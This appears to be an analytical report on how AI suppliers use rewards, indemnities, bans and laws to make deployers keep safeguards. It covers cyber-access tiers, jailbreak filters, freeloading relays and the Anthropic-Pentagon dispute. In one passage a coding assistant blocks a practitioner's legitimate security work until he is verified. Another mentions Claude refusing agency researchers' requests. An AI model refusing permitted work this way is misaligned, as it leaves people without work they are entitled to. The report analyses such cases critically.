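Anthropic can check some of these requirements much better than others. Its developer console keeps a workspace inactive until the workspace's API keys meet the rules, so Anthropic is almost certain to detect a violation of that requirement. For background checks, it relies largely on the applicant's word. It also lets approved firms use the model on behalf of clients if their own staff review everything the clients receive, but it can't observe those reviews.

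OpenAI's equivalent is called Daybreak. The lower tier, Daybreak Blue, gives approved defenders the general-purpose model GPT-5.6 Sol with looser safeguards. Daybreak Red adds GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained for security work. OpenAI verifies identities, monitors use and restricts accounts to approved purposes. The contract for Trusted Access for Cyber, the scheme that governs Daybreak, also requires customers to report suspected unauthorised use immediately. Suppliers tend to request incident reports rather than require them, so OpenAI gets a firmer commitment in return for access.

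OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* limits the access to a customer's internal security work, and a customer can't get the specialised model just by paying. Selected security companies can do more. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) describes a partner programme for firms that protect other organisations. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* names Cloudflare and Cisco among the companies that may build the models into their own products.

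OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives an unusually direct measure of what a deployer gains. OpenAI sent each version a set of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits together. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 per cent of them with ordinary safeguards and 2.0 per cent under Daybreak Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0 per cent. For this kind of work, almost all the gain comes from the upper tier, while Blue helps with more routine defence. The test is OpenAI's own and measures how often a model responds, not how well. On another internal test, of finding and writing up flaws, GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol.

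OpenAI has restricted its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, more heavily. It delayed the release in August after Astra reached critical hacking abilities in safety testing. The version it began releasing in September refuses advanced cyber requests, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the full capabilities. OpenAI plans to widen access through Daybreak, so a firm that qualifies for Daybreak now also improves its chances of getting wider access to Astra, but it has to trust OpenAI to carry out that plan.

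These rewards are cheap for a supplier. It pays for the reviews and accepts some risk of misuse, but a verified customer keeps paying for the model and may well use it more. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude* described the programme as free to join, so the deployer's main expense is the security controls. OpenAI also subsidises defenders that have little money. In *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), it committed $1 billion to cheaper access, training and support, with priority for essential services such as water utilities and for organisations such as local governments and community banks. Some of this is closer to aid than inducement, since OpenAI chooses the recipients partly by need.

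By September 2026, 2,000 organisations and workspaces had approval for Daybreak. Neither company appears to have published how many applicants it rejected, or whether approved firms became more secure. The approvals are weak evidence of changed behaviour, because a firm with accredited testers probably used multi-factor authentication already, and a criminal will either stay away or lie. The programmes may sort deployers more than they change them. Sorting is still useful, because the supplier can keep tight safeguards on everyone it hasn't verified.

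From 15 December 2026, Anthropic will no longer allow long-lived API keys in its Defense tier. Many firms probably still use such keys, so the share that gives them up to gain or keep access would be a better test of how much they value the reward, if Anthropic publishes that figure.

Some deployers can't earn the reward however well they behave. An earlier October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* includes among its grounds for refusal an organisation's legal environment and whether it primarily serves military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. Anthropic also kept most customers of Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service, out of the programme because Bedrock did not yet support human review of automated safety flags. A supplier that makes monitoring a condition can't offer the reward to anyone running downloaded weights on their own machines, because it can't monitor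 them. Most deployers are also not security firms, and a company like the one behind the tutoring app has no use for a model that writes exploits.

### Legal indemnity for customers that keep safeguards on

An indemnity, a promise to cover someone else's legal losses, can appeal to a much wider range of deployers. Under its Customer Copyright Commitment, Microsoft defends customers against certain intellectual property claims over what its AI products generate. When Microsoft extended the promise to its Azure OpenAI service, it required customers to use its guardrails to qualify.

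Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* requires Azure OpenAI customers to include a standing instruction in their product telling the model not to infringe copyright. They must also test whether the product reproduces other people's material, deal with any significant problem and keep a report. If the product generates open-ended text, they must switch on two filters, one that blocks known protected text and one that blocks jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). For code, customers may let the first filter label protected material instead of blocking it, provided they follow the licence cited in the label. Customers usually get six months to adopt a new requirement.

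Nobody has to check whether a customer met Microsoft's requirements until someone sues, at which point the customer must prove that it did. Undetected violators would keep a cancellable discount, but they get no money from this arrangement. Microsoft examines only the few customers that make a claim, and it can refuse those that didn't comply. Customers pay for testing and record-keeping, while Microsoft pays for the lawsuits it covers.

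The weakness is that the indemnity is worth only as much as a customer expects to lose in lawsuits without it. Suppose a firm that is indifferent to risk sees a 1-in-500 chance each year of a copyright claim costing $2 million. The indemnity is worth $4,000 a year to that firm. But a start-up with $200,000 in assets can't lose more than that before it goes bankrupt, so the indemnity is worth only about $400 a year to its owners. Such small firms get the least from the offer, and they may also be the least likely to have a safety team.

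The indemnity also covers a narrow kind of harm. TechTarget's *Microsoft Copilot Copyright Commitment explained* notes that it excludes trademark claims, such as a claim that a generated logo resembles an existing one. Of the required measures, only the jailbreak filter does much for broader safety. A hospital chatbot could meet every copyright condition and still give patients dangerous advice, although Microsoft's separate code of conduct would continue to apply. Microsoft does not seem to have published how many customers qualify or how many claims it has paid or refused.

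A supplier could offer the same deal for other harms, but the law may limit it. Colorado's new law on automated decisions voids contract clauses that indemnify a party for its own discriminatory acts, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). A supplier therefore couldn't reward a hiring company for keeping bias checks on by promising to pay if the company itself discriminated. Suppliers may also want protection for themselves where misuse could do great damage. OpenAI's Trusted Access contract makes the customer indemnify OpenAI against claims arising from use that breaches the terms, with no cap on the customer's liability.

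### Free tools that make compliance cheaper

OpenAI runs a free moderation endpoint that labels text and images in categories such as violence or self-harm. It also publishes the open-weight classifier gpt-oss-safeguard. Microsoft's *Content risk mitigation strategies with Azure AI* provided ready-made safety instructions to paste into a product. The company's *Harms mitigation strategies with Azure AI* described content filters that were on by default, at a medium setting, for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm.

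Strictly speaking, free compliance tools are not inducements, because a deployer can take one without promising anything. They lower the cost of complying (c in the compliance condition) without changing the reward or the penalty. Suppose a free tool halves every deployer's costs in the worked example, so that they range from $0 to $5,000 a year. The threat of cut-off, which is worth $1,500 to weakly dependent deployers, then secures 30 per cent compliance among them instead of 15. The $8,000 reward secures 80 per cent instead of 40. A tool can therefore make the other methods more effective, and the supplier has to build it only once.

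Making compliance cheaper has little effect on a deployer that doesn't care about the harm and is very unlikely to be caught, because doing nothing is still cheaper. Free tools matter most for well-meaning firms that lack money or expertise, including those that have weakened their models' refusals without noticing. A filter on the model's output can catch some harmful answers even if the firm never discovers the problem.

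Open-weight classifiers also reach deployers that suppliers can neither monitor nor cut off. Someone who has downloaded a model can run the classifier beside it without opening an account. They pay for the computing and can switch the classifier off whenever they like. A default filter such as Microsoft's, by contrast, stays on unless the deployer takes a step to remove it.

Software can meet only some of the suppliers' requirements. A classifier can flag a message about self-harm, but the deployer still has to find the qualified person who is meant to review a diagnosis. Counts of downloads or calls to a service would not show whether these tools work, because they don't measure how many products became safer. A useful study would compare harmful outputs from similar products before and after their makers got the tool, but nobody seems to have published one.

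### Certificates and insurance

An insurer can reward safe deployers by charging them less, or by covering them when it would refuse others. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, has built a certificate called AIUC-1 around this idea, for companies that sell or use AI agents (systems that take actions as well as answer questions). To earn it, a company writes policies, adds technical controls and submits its agent to outside auditing and testing, in areas that include security, safety and data protection. The company pays for this and gets a certificate to show its customers, along with a better chance of insurance for losses that the agent causes.

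Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, issued optional clauses for use from January 2026 that exclude generative AI claims from general liability policies. Such exclusions make specialised cover more valuable to firms, but they don't by themselves improve safety, because an insurer that excludes every AI claim removes cover from careful and careless deployers alike.

No published evidence shows that AIUC-1 or AI insurance reduces harm. The nearest comparison is cyber insurance, which covers companies against hacking and data breaches. Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues (2019), in *Content analysis of cyber insurance policies*, examined documents that insurers had filed with American state regulators. Insurers asked applicants about their security, but premiums depended more on a firm's size, measured by assets or revenue, than on its security controls. A firm that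 improved its security might therefore save little. MacColl, Nurse and Sullivan (2021), in *Cyber Insurance and the Cyber Security Challenge*, focused mainly on Britain and found that insurance had done less to improve security practice than policymakers had hoped.

Insurers became stricter after ransomware losses rose around 2020, and many began to require multi-factor authentication before they would offer cover. This requirement probably did more than small discounts to increase adoption, though its effect is hard to separate from that of the fear of ransomware itself. It also gave applicants a reason to overstate their security. In 2022 Travelers, a large American insurer, sued to cancel the policy of International Control Services, alleging that the company had falsely attested to using multi-factor authentication. Travelers learned of the problem only after an attack, and the company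 agreed to the cancellation.

AI insurers will have the same difficulty with human review and other controls inside a deployer's business. They also have less data for setting prices than cyber insurers, who had years of claims, because AI agents are new and change every few months. An insurer that can't tell which safeguards reduce losses may give discounts for whichever ones are easiest to document.

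### What safe-harbour laws give, and to whom

A safe harbour spares a firm a penalty, or makes a lawsuit against it harder to win, if the firm takes specified precautions at its own expense. Three American states have recently passed or rewritten laws of this general kind, and the final texts offer deployers less than the early debate suggested.

California's legislators considerably weakened the reward in SB 813 before the governor signed it on 9 September 2026. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes a version under which courts would have presumed that a developer certified by an approved private body had taken reasonable care, unless the injured person proved otherwise. According to CalMatters' *SB 813*, this presumption covered developers of AI applications as well as models, so the maker of the tutoring app could have qualified, but a school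 that only used the app could not.

In the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, an audit is only "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit. This applies to claims over the development, modification or use of an AI system, so it covers suppliers, fine-tuners and ordinary users. Deployers in general thus gained a weak benefit, while developers lost the prospect of a strong one. But an audit could also help the injured person's case if it found a fault that the deployer never fixed.

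Audits are voluntary. A firm that wants one can hire an independent verification organisation, an auditor that the state has designated as competent to assess AI risks. The firm pays market rates, and the payment can't depend on the result. The state has until 1 January 2028 to set the criteria for these auditors, so there is no take-up to measure yet. An earlier version from 2026, summarised by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, also had a "minimum compliance standard" and a higher "advanced safety standard". The higher standard might have given firms a reason to do more than the minimum, but the final text includes neither.

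*Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, presents the law as the first of its kind in the country. The software industry group BSA had called it premature because California has no general requirement for private AI audits. For deployers, the objection has merit, because without a requirement or a firm legal benefit, their main reason to buy an audit may be that customers or insurers ask for one.

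Texas law offers more, at least as written. Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, protects developers and deployers from liability under the statute if they discover a violation through testing, feedback or following state guidelines. An internal review also counts, provided the firm substantially complies with a recognised risk framework, such as the generative AI framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Read literally, this defence requires a firm to find the violation but not to fix it, though a court might well expect both. A separate defence applies when another person uses the system in a prohibited way. It should mostly help suppliers and platforms whose customers or users misbehave.

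The protection does little for most deployers because the statute prohibits little that they would do. Its rules for private firms mainly concern intentional wrongs, such as designing a system to encourage suicide or to discriminate unlawfully. Only the state can sue under the statute, and the attorney general must first give the firm 60 days to cure the violation. Penalties run from $10,000 to $12,000 for a curable violation and from $80,000 to $200,000 for an incurable one. A firm that cures a violation in time pays no penalty, so F in the compliance condition is zero the first time the state catches it. A firm that cares only about money therefore has no reason under this law to fix a curable problem before the attorney general notifies it.

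Colorado has mostly removed duties from its AI law. Its 2024 AI Act would have required firms to maintain a risk-management framework and conduct impact assessments for high-stakes systems. The governor signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, so the original act will never take effect (Morrison Foerster, 2026). Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) notes that the new version drops both duties. Companies that built compliance programmes early may be slower to act on the next legislative promise.

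The replacement takes effect on 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit by the AI developer xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). It gives developers and deployers 60 days to cure a violation where that is possible. Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision-Making Technology* adds that knowing or repeated violations don't qualify and that the cure provisions expire in 2030. The exception for knowing violations avoids part of the gap in the Texas law, since a firm that deliberately waits to be caught can't count on a cure period. From January 2028 the attorney general must report annually on enforcement and the cure periods offered, which may produce the first real data on how deployers respond.

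### Is withheld access really a threat?

A deployer might object that verified access is not a reward, because the supplier makes its model refuse legitimate work and then restores the ability only to customers that accept its conditions. *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, by the security practitioner Helton, describes how Anthropic's coding tool unexpectedly blocked his work and directed him to apply for verification. Anthropic approved him a few days later.

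Whether the objection succeeds depends on what the deployer had before. No customer lost anything when OpenAI offered GPT-5.6-Cyber to verified defenders, because the model was new. A supplier makes a threat, as defined here, if it blocks work that a customer was already doing with the same model and lifts the block only on conditions. Helton's case falls somewhere in between. The error message suggested that he switch to an older Claude model if the refusals continued. As long as that model did the job and remained available, he could decline verification without being worse off than before. If Anthropic later withdrew the older model, declining would leave him without something he used to have.

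A firm that declines verification may lose clients to verified rivals that find flaws faster. Verified firms also advertise their status, as Münch did for his company in *Mondoo Accepted into Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program*. The supplier hasn't taken anything from the firm that declined, so its offer remains an inducement, but the firm may find it harder to refuse as more of its competitors accept.

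The objection applies to insurers and lawmakers too. A company whose general policy covered AI claims loses that cover when its insurer adds an exclusion, even if another insurer then offers cover to certified firms. Texas relieves firms of penalties that the same statute created. California's SB 813, by contrast, creates no liability for ignoring its standards, so a firm that skips the audit is legally no worse off than before, except that an audited rival might gain an advantage in court.

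Suppliers can avoid some of this by letting existing customers keep their old terms. When Anthropic introduced its new tiers, it let organisations already in the programme keep using the same models under their old terms, and applied the new structure to newer models. In August, by contrast, OpenAI told all individual Daybreak users to adopt hardware security keys from 1 September. The demand was small and sensible, but a user who had joined in July had to meet it or, presumably, lose access.

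## Threats and sanctions, and how deployers have answered them

The usual sanction against an AI deployer is loss of access to the model. Suppliers impose it often. Anthropic, for example, banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026. Outsiders know much less about how deployers respond to threats, because the public evidence consists mostly of suppliers' totals and a few disputes that reached the press.

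### From detection to appeal

If a pupil keeps asking the tutoring app how to make a weapon, the app passes each request to the supplier, whose classifiers may flag it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the procedure OpenAI described for GPT-4. Automated systems looked for content that might break the rules, and human reviewers checked that those systems were blocking the right things. A user who repeatedly sent such content could get a warning, a temporary suspension or, in severe cases, a ban. OpenAI also investigated unusual API traffic to learn about new kinds of abuse.

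If the app's maker sends user identifiers, the supplier can act against the one pupil who made the forbidden request. Otherwise any sanction falls on the maker's account, which gives the maker a reason to watch its users even though it never asked for anything forbidden itself.

A supplier can slow the service down as a step between a warning and a suspension. This hurts the deployer at once, and the supplier can easily reverse it. But neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's terms commit the company to following these steps in order. Anthropic writes that it "may" warn, suspend or terminate, so a deployer can't count on a warning before losing access.

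Banned users can appeal to Anthropic. In the first half of 2026 they filed 398,000 appeals, and Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans, which is about 11 per cent of the appeals, or 0.4 per cent of the bans. The second figure is approximate, since some appeals probably concerned earlier bans. The share of mistaken bans could be higher, because many people who lose an account never appeal. Winning an appeal also helps a business less than a consumer, because a consumer can use another chatbot while waiting, but the tutoring company may have no product to sell.

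The number of bans has grown quickly. Anthropic (2025) reported 690,000 for the first half of 2025, and Anthropic (2026) reported 1.45 million for the second half. The latest figure is almost eight times the second-half total. More users, better detection and more fake accounts could each explain part of the rise. The total also combines bans of consumers with bans of business customers, and bans for breaking the usage policy with bans for use from countries that Anthropic doesn't serve. It doesn't measure how many deployers lost access for ignoring a safety requirement, or how many complied after a warning.

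### How much suppliers disclose about enforcement

Wan and colleagues scored 13 AI companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they make public. Five of the questions concern the acceptable use policy, which sets out what users may and may not do. The companies earned 69 per cent of the points on these five, compared with about 41 per cent on all 100. Only Anthropic earned all five points.

The 69 per cent overstates the companies' performance, because two of the five points are for stating who may use the model and for what, and all 13 companies earned both. The other three are for describing how the company enforces its policy, publishing figures on how often it does so, and explaining how its policies differ between regions. The scores imply that the companies earned 19 of the 39 points available for these. Meta earned none, while OpenAI, xAI, Mistral, Midjourney, Alibaba and DeepSeek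 earned one each.

Disclosure can also decline. OpenAI's account of warnings, suspensions and bans counted towards its score in 2024. For the 2025 index, Wan and colleagues compare that account with a passage about the o3 model, which mentions only that the model can refuse to create an image if the request may break the rules. The index measures what a company publishes, which can differ from what it does. OpenAI may well have kept the same procedure and stopped describing it in the documents it submitted.

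The 2025 edition also dropped questions about whether companies justify enforcement decisions and allow appeals, replacing them with the questions on frequency and regional differences. A company can now get full marks without giving banned customers any way to appeal. The right to appeal may matter more than the statistics to a deployer with staff to pay.

Some suppliers have little usage information to disclose. IBM and Writer, which sell mainly to businesses, acknowledged that they lack important information from deployers about how much people use their models and for what. They can't credibly threaten to punish a deployer for conduct they don't know about.

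A supplier has some reason to keep its detection methods secret, since describing them in detail would help people evade detection. That doesn't justify withholding how many business customers it warned, how many fixed the problem and how many it cut off. Deployers could use those figures to judge how seriously to take a warning, and researchers would have data that this subject mostly lacks.

### Why threats weaken once the weights are public

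A supplier can't switch off a model once a deployer has downloaded it, but can still forbid certain uses in a licence or policy and threaten to sue. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined how often suppliers set up such a threat. They read the model card, the page that describes a model to potential users, for each of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face on 11 January 2026.

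Nearly all the models had a card, and 85 per cent stated a licence, but only 21.2 per cent referred to an acceptable use policy. A permissive licence, such as Apache 2.0 or MIT, covered 61.4 per cent of the models and lets people use, change and pass on a model for almost any purpose. Alibaba's Qwen models made up 19.2 per cent of the sample. Alibaba has published a usage policy for them, but the cards and licences don't mention it, so many people who download a Qwen model have probably never seen it.

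Chae and colleagues give several reasons why a court might not enforce such a policy. A permissive licence grants rights without requiring the user's agreement, whereas a list of banned uses generally binds people only if they accept it. American courts have been sceptical of terms that a website merely links to. If the licence gives broad, unconditional permission, a separate policy that takes some of it back contradicts the licence, and a court may follow the licence instead. Even a stricter licence may have a weak legal basis, because open-source licences rely on copyright, and it is unsettled whether copyright protects model weights.

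Some suppliers avoid part of this problem by writing the banned uses into the licence. Meta does this for Llama, and 17.8 per cent of the sample had a custom licence of this kind. Such a licence gives the supplier a better legal case, but the supplier still has to discover the breach, and a company that runs Llama on its own machines sends nothing to Meta. In the compliance condition, a better licence may raise the penalty, F, but the detection probability, p, stays close to zero for anything the company doesn't reveal.

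The survey counts models rather than deployers, and a few popular models may account for much of the actual use. It also covers only what suppliers wrote, not what anyone did. The legal argument seems a sound reason for doubt, though few courts have tested it. Chae and colleagues want suppliers to adopt standard use policies and licences designed for open-weight models. Honest deployers would then know what suppliers expect of them, which is probably more useful than the threat of a lawsuit.

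Service providers can still pressure people who use open weights. A hosting platform can remove a modified model, a cloud company can close an account, and a payment company can stop processing a platform's sales. Each can threaten only deployers that need its service.

### Relays that hide the user

A supplier that runs the model itself can also be unable to tell who its deployers are, because some of them reach the model through a relay. A relay accepts requests from other people's software, passes them to the supplier under its own account and sends back the answers. Some relays have the supplier's permission, but Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading*, studied software that breaks the supplier's terms by turning free access meant for the supplier's own website or app into a separate API.

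They found 513 open-source projects of this kind, drawing on 64 AI services. Of the 62 services whose terms they could read, 58 explicitly banned at least one of the practices involved, such as automated access, account sharing or redistribution. The bans haven't stopped people from writing the software. Ninety-three per cent of the projects date from 2026, although the count would miss any that their owners had deleted earlier.

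Relays weaken a threat because they separate the person who breaks a rule from the account that the supplier can punish. Suppose 200 people use one relay and one of them asks for malware. If the supplier bans the relay's account, which is the one it sees, the other 199 people lose access, and the one who wanted malware can look for another relay. A deployer that expects this has little reason to fear the supplier. It may also never have agreed to the supplier's terms, or even read them.

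Hou and colleagues covered only free access and public code. They left out projects that rely solely on paid subscriptions or developer APIs, so their count does not indicate the size of the paid resale market. They also counted projects rather than users. Ten projects held 89 per cent of all the stars that GitHub users gave to show interest. If use is similarly concentrated, suppliers could affect much of it by acting against a few large projects, at least until others replaced them.

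Since 20 November 2026, OpenAI has required businesses to get approval before giving third parties direct access to its models. This addresses part of this problem, because an approved business can lose its approval and can pass on information about its users. The rule is less effective against businesses that never apply, because OpenAI has to find them first.

### Four disputes with deployers

In each of the four disputes below, a company pressured an AI deployer and the result became public. The two from 2021 are historical examples, because the models and OpenAI's rules have changed a great deal since then.

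| Deployer | Demand | Threat or sanction | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| FoloToy, 2025 | Keep an AI toy safe for children | OpenAI suspended its access | Withdrew the toy, then relaunched it after a safety review |
| Latitude, 2021 | Stop sexual stories about children | Possible loss of GPT-3 | Added a filter, and later moved to other suppliers |
| Project December, 2021 | Filter and monitor conversations | Loss of GPT-3 | Refused, lost access and changed models |
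| Civitai, 2025 | Restrict sexual and other sensitive content | Loss of card payments | Tightened some rules, refused a full ban and lost card payments |

FoloToy sells toys that talk with children through an AI model. In November 2025 the US PIRG Education Fund, an American consumer group, reported that the company's teddy bear Kumma had told testers where to find knives and matches and had discussed sexual topics. The bear ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. OpenAI suspended FoloToy for breaking its policies, and FoloToy stopped selling the bear and announced a safety audit. By the end of the month the bear was back on sale, and news reports described it as using OpenAI's models again.

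This could be compliance or token compliance, a visible change that leaves the underlying problem in place. A review of about a week might be long enough to add a filter and switch to a better model, but it is rather short for checking how a toy behaves in long conversations with young children. Independent tests of the relaunched bear would be better evidence than FoloToy's announcement. OpenAI's sanction also came after outside testers had published their findings, so FoloToy faced bad publicity and the loss of its supplier at the same time. It might have withdrawn the toy because of the publicity alone.

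Latitude complied with a demand from OpenAI and later switched to other suppliers' models. Its text adventure game, AI Dungeon, used GPT-3 to continue stories that players began. OpenAI found through monitoring that some players were generating sexual stories about children, and it told Latitude to act. OpenAI doesn't seem to have threatened Latitude publicly, but it could have ended the company's access. Latitude introduced a filter in April 2021. The filter also blocked innocent stories, and players objected both to that and to the prospect of staff reading their private ones. Latitude lost some of its customers' goodwill by meeting the demand, though the demand was hard to argue with. It later revised its approach.

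Jason Rohrer, an independent game designer, ran Project December, a website where people could create chatbots with personalities of their choice. One man used it to imitate his dead fiancée. OpenAI wanted Rohrer to add filters and monitor what users discussed, but he regarded the conversations as private and refused. OpenAI ended his access in September 2021, and he kept the site going with other models. OpenAI no longer supplied a product it considered risky, but the site's users didn't get the safeguards it had asked for.

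Civitai hosts image-generating models that its users have made or modified. Payment companies, which supplied no AI, put pressure on it, and it met only part of their demand. In April 2025 Civitai banned several kinds of extreme content, and in May it banned models made to depict real people, citing payment companies' requirements and new laws. But it would not remove all sexual material, and its card processor stopped serving it that month. Civitai looked for other ways to take payments.

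Both of the 2021 deployers could switch to other models, though these were much weaker than GPT-3. The compliance condition implies that a supplier's threat can't hurt a deployer more than switching would, and good substitutes are easier to find now. Civitai's losses suggest that a payment company can sometimes apply more pressure than a model supplier. But payment companies use that pressure to avoid legal and reputational trouble, and their demands may only partly overlap with what makes a model safe.

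### When the customer threatens the supplier

In Anthropic's largest dispute over usage limits in 2026, the pressure came from the deployer, the US Department of Defense (which also calls itself the Department of War). According to Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, the department had signed contracts of up to $200 million each with four American AI companies, including Anthropic, in July 2025. It then asked to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic wanted exceptions for fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans.

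After the talks failed, President Trump told federal agencies on 27 February 2026 to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would have the company designated a supply chain risk. The formal decision followed on 3 March. This label normally applies to companies with ties to foreign adversaries. It lets the government stop buying a company's products and also stop its contractors from using them.

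A government can threaten a supplier with much more than the loss of its own business, which a private deployer can hardly ever do. If the department had only taken its money elsewhere, as an ordinary customer could, Anthropic would have lost a contract worth at most $200 million. The designation also put Anthropic's business with other companies at risk. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reported that Anthropic itself estimates the lost business in the billions of dollars.

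Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts because the department had relied on two statutes. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California struck down one designation. She found that the department had retaliated against Anthropic for publicly criticising it during the negotiations (Law360, *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*). *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that under her ruling the department may reject Anthropic's terms and choose another supplier, but may not use powers outside the contract to punish the company for refusing.

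On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, in a case about a 2018 procurement law. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority required the department to show only that its concern was reasonable, and that the risk didn't have to involve bad intent. The court cited Claude's refusals of requests from researchers at one agency, and an occasion when Anthropic objected that a possible military operation would break its terms. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic had later resolved the refusals. The dissenting judge thought the law did require malicious intent.

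The second designation stands for now. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicts that the court will agree, because it has reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018, but three cases are weak evidence for a forecast.

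The threat has hurt Anthropic but doesn't appear to have changed its terms. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that on 20 November the department's technology chief, Emil Michael, was still complaining on television that the terms ruled out weapons development and managing a battlefield. That is a broader description than the two exceptions Anthropic says it asked for. The company could afford to refuse. Harris and Cho describe a surge in public use of Claude alongside caution among contractors, and Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November. A small supplier that earned most of its income from one government would have found it much harder to refuse.

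The department also had alternatives, and by 1 May it had agreed to use AI from xAI, Google and six other technology companies in its classified systems. Yet it seems to have still needed Claude for a while. Freedom Bunker, citing CNBC, reported that the military used Anthropic's models in the Iran war even after the talks had collapsed. Neither side needed the other as much as the other may have hoped, which helps explain why neither gave way.

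Contractors that use Claude are also deployers, and one that has followed every Anthropic rule may still have to stop using Claude in its work for the department. Steptoe reports that the department had already told some contractors to do so. Such a firm might reasonably prefer a supplier with fewer safety requirements, because that supplier is less likely to quarrel with the government.

Seventeen former national security officials made a related argument in a court filing on 20 October. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* quotes their warning that no company can keep its safety commitments if "any safeguard DOD dislikes" may lead to a designation. The officials oppose the ruling and their warning is a prediction, but it is plausible because other suppliers can see the consequences of the refusal. The department has a real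 interest in software that won't refuse an instruction in the middle of an operation. It could have met that need by buying from another supplier, without restricting what its contractors buy.

### Legal penalties that reach deployers

In the European Union, some legal penalties already apply to deployers. The AI Act has banned certain uses since February 2025, such as inferring employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban covers firms that use such a system as well as those that sell it. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

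Most of the duties that resemble suppliers' safety requirements have been postponed until 2 December 2027. From then, deployers that use AI for high-risk purposes such as hiring and education will have to follow the system's instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, monitor how it works and keep its logs for at least six months. Breaching these duties can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover, whichever is higher, so a hospital group with a turnover of €1 billion could face up to €30 million. For small and medium-sized companies the lower figure is the limit, so a firm with a turnover of €10 million could face at most €300,000.

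Until then, a European firm that lets a model reject job applicants without human review may break its supplier's terms without breaking this part of the AI Act. But EU data protection law already restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect people, and employers remain responsible for unlawful discrimination whether or not they use software.

American deployers face the Texas statute, Colorado's from January 2027, and general consumer protection law, which can do more than either statute. In December 2023 the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, announced a settlement that barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years. The agency alleged that Rite Aid's system had wrongly flagged shoppers as likely thieves and that the company had failed to take reasonable precautions. It took action against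 Rite Aid even though the company had bought the technology from outside vendors.

A legal penalty can exceed anything a supplier could impose, and it still applies if a deployer changes suppliers or downloads a model. But somebody has to detect the violation. A regulator sees even less of a deployer's daily traffic than the supplier does, though it can demand records, interview staff and receive complaints from people who were harmed.

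### Why publicised cases can't show how often threats work

Of the four deployers above, one refused outright, one refused in part and one complied but later left. These cases do not show that threats usually fail, because refusals are more likely to become public than compliance. A deployer that quickly fixes its filter after a warning has no reason to tell anyone, and neither does the supplier, while a refusal produces a cancelled account, angry users and someone willing to talk to a reporter.

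Uneven press coverage can greatly distort how often threats seem to work. In an invented example, suppliers threaten 1,000 deployers, of whom 900 comply and 100 refuse. If the press reports 1 in 300 of the compliant cases and 1 in 10 of the refusals, readers will see 3 successes and 10 failures. Threats will seem to work 23 per cent of the time, though they worked in 90 per cent of cases. No one knows the real reporting rates, so no one can correct for them.

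Threats can also look more effective than they are. A deployer may promise to comply, satisfy the supplier and quietly go back to what it was doing, and the case counts as a success until somebody checks. Deployers that use a relay or downloaded weights may never receive a threat, so they are counted as neither successes nor failures, although they may include some of those least willing to comply.

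Threats can also work before anyone breaks a rule. A supplier's enforcement figures omit both firms that read the terms and decided not to build a prohibited product and firms that would have behaved well without any terms. Telling the two apart would require comparing similar deployers that faced different threats. A supplier could do this by randomly varying the wording or timing of its warnings and then measuring how many customers fixed the problem, left or broke the rule again. Suppliers already hold most of the data needed, but none appears to have published such a test.

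## Surveys and laboratory studies that compare rewards with threats

Most direct comparisons of rewards with threats come from marketing researchers' surveys of manufacturers and the dealers that sell their goods, and from experiments by psychologists and economists, mostly with individuals. Dealers tend to be happier with a manufacturer that rewards them and to quarrel with one that threatens them. Far fewer studies measure whether dealers did what the manufacturer wanted, and in those, the advantage of rewards over threats is much less clear.

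### Six ways to influence a dealer

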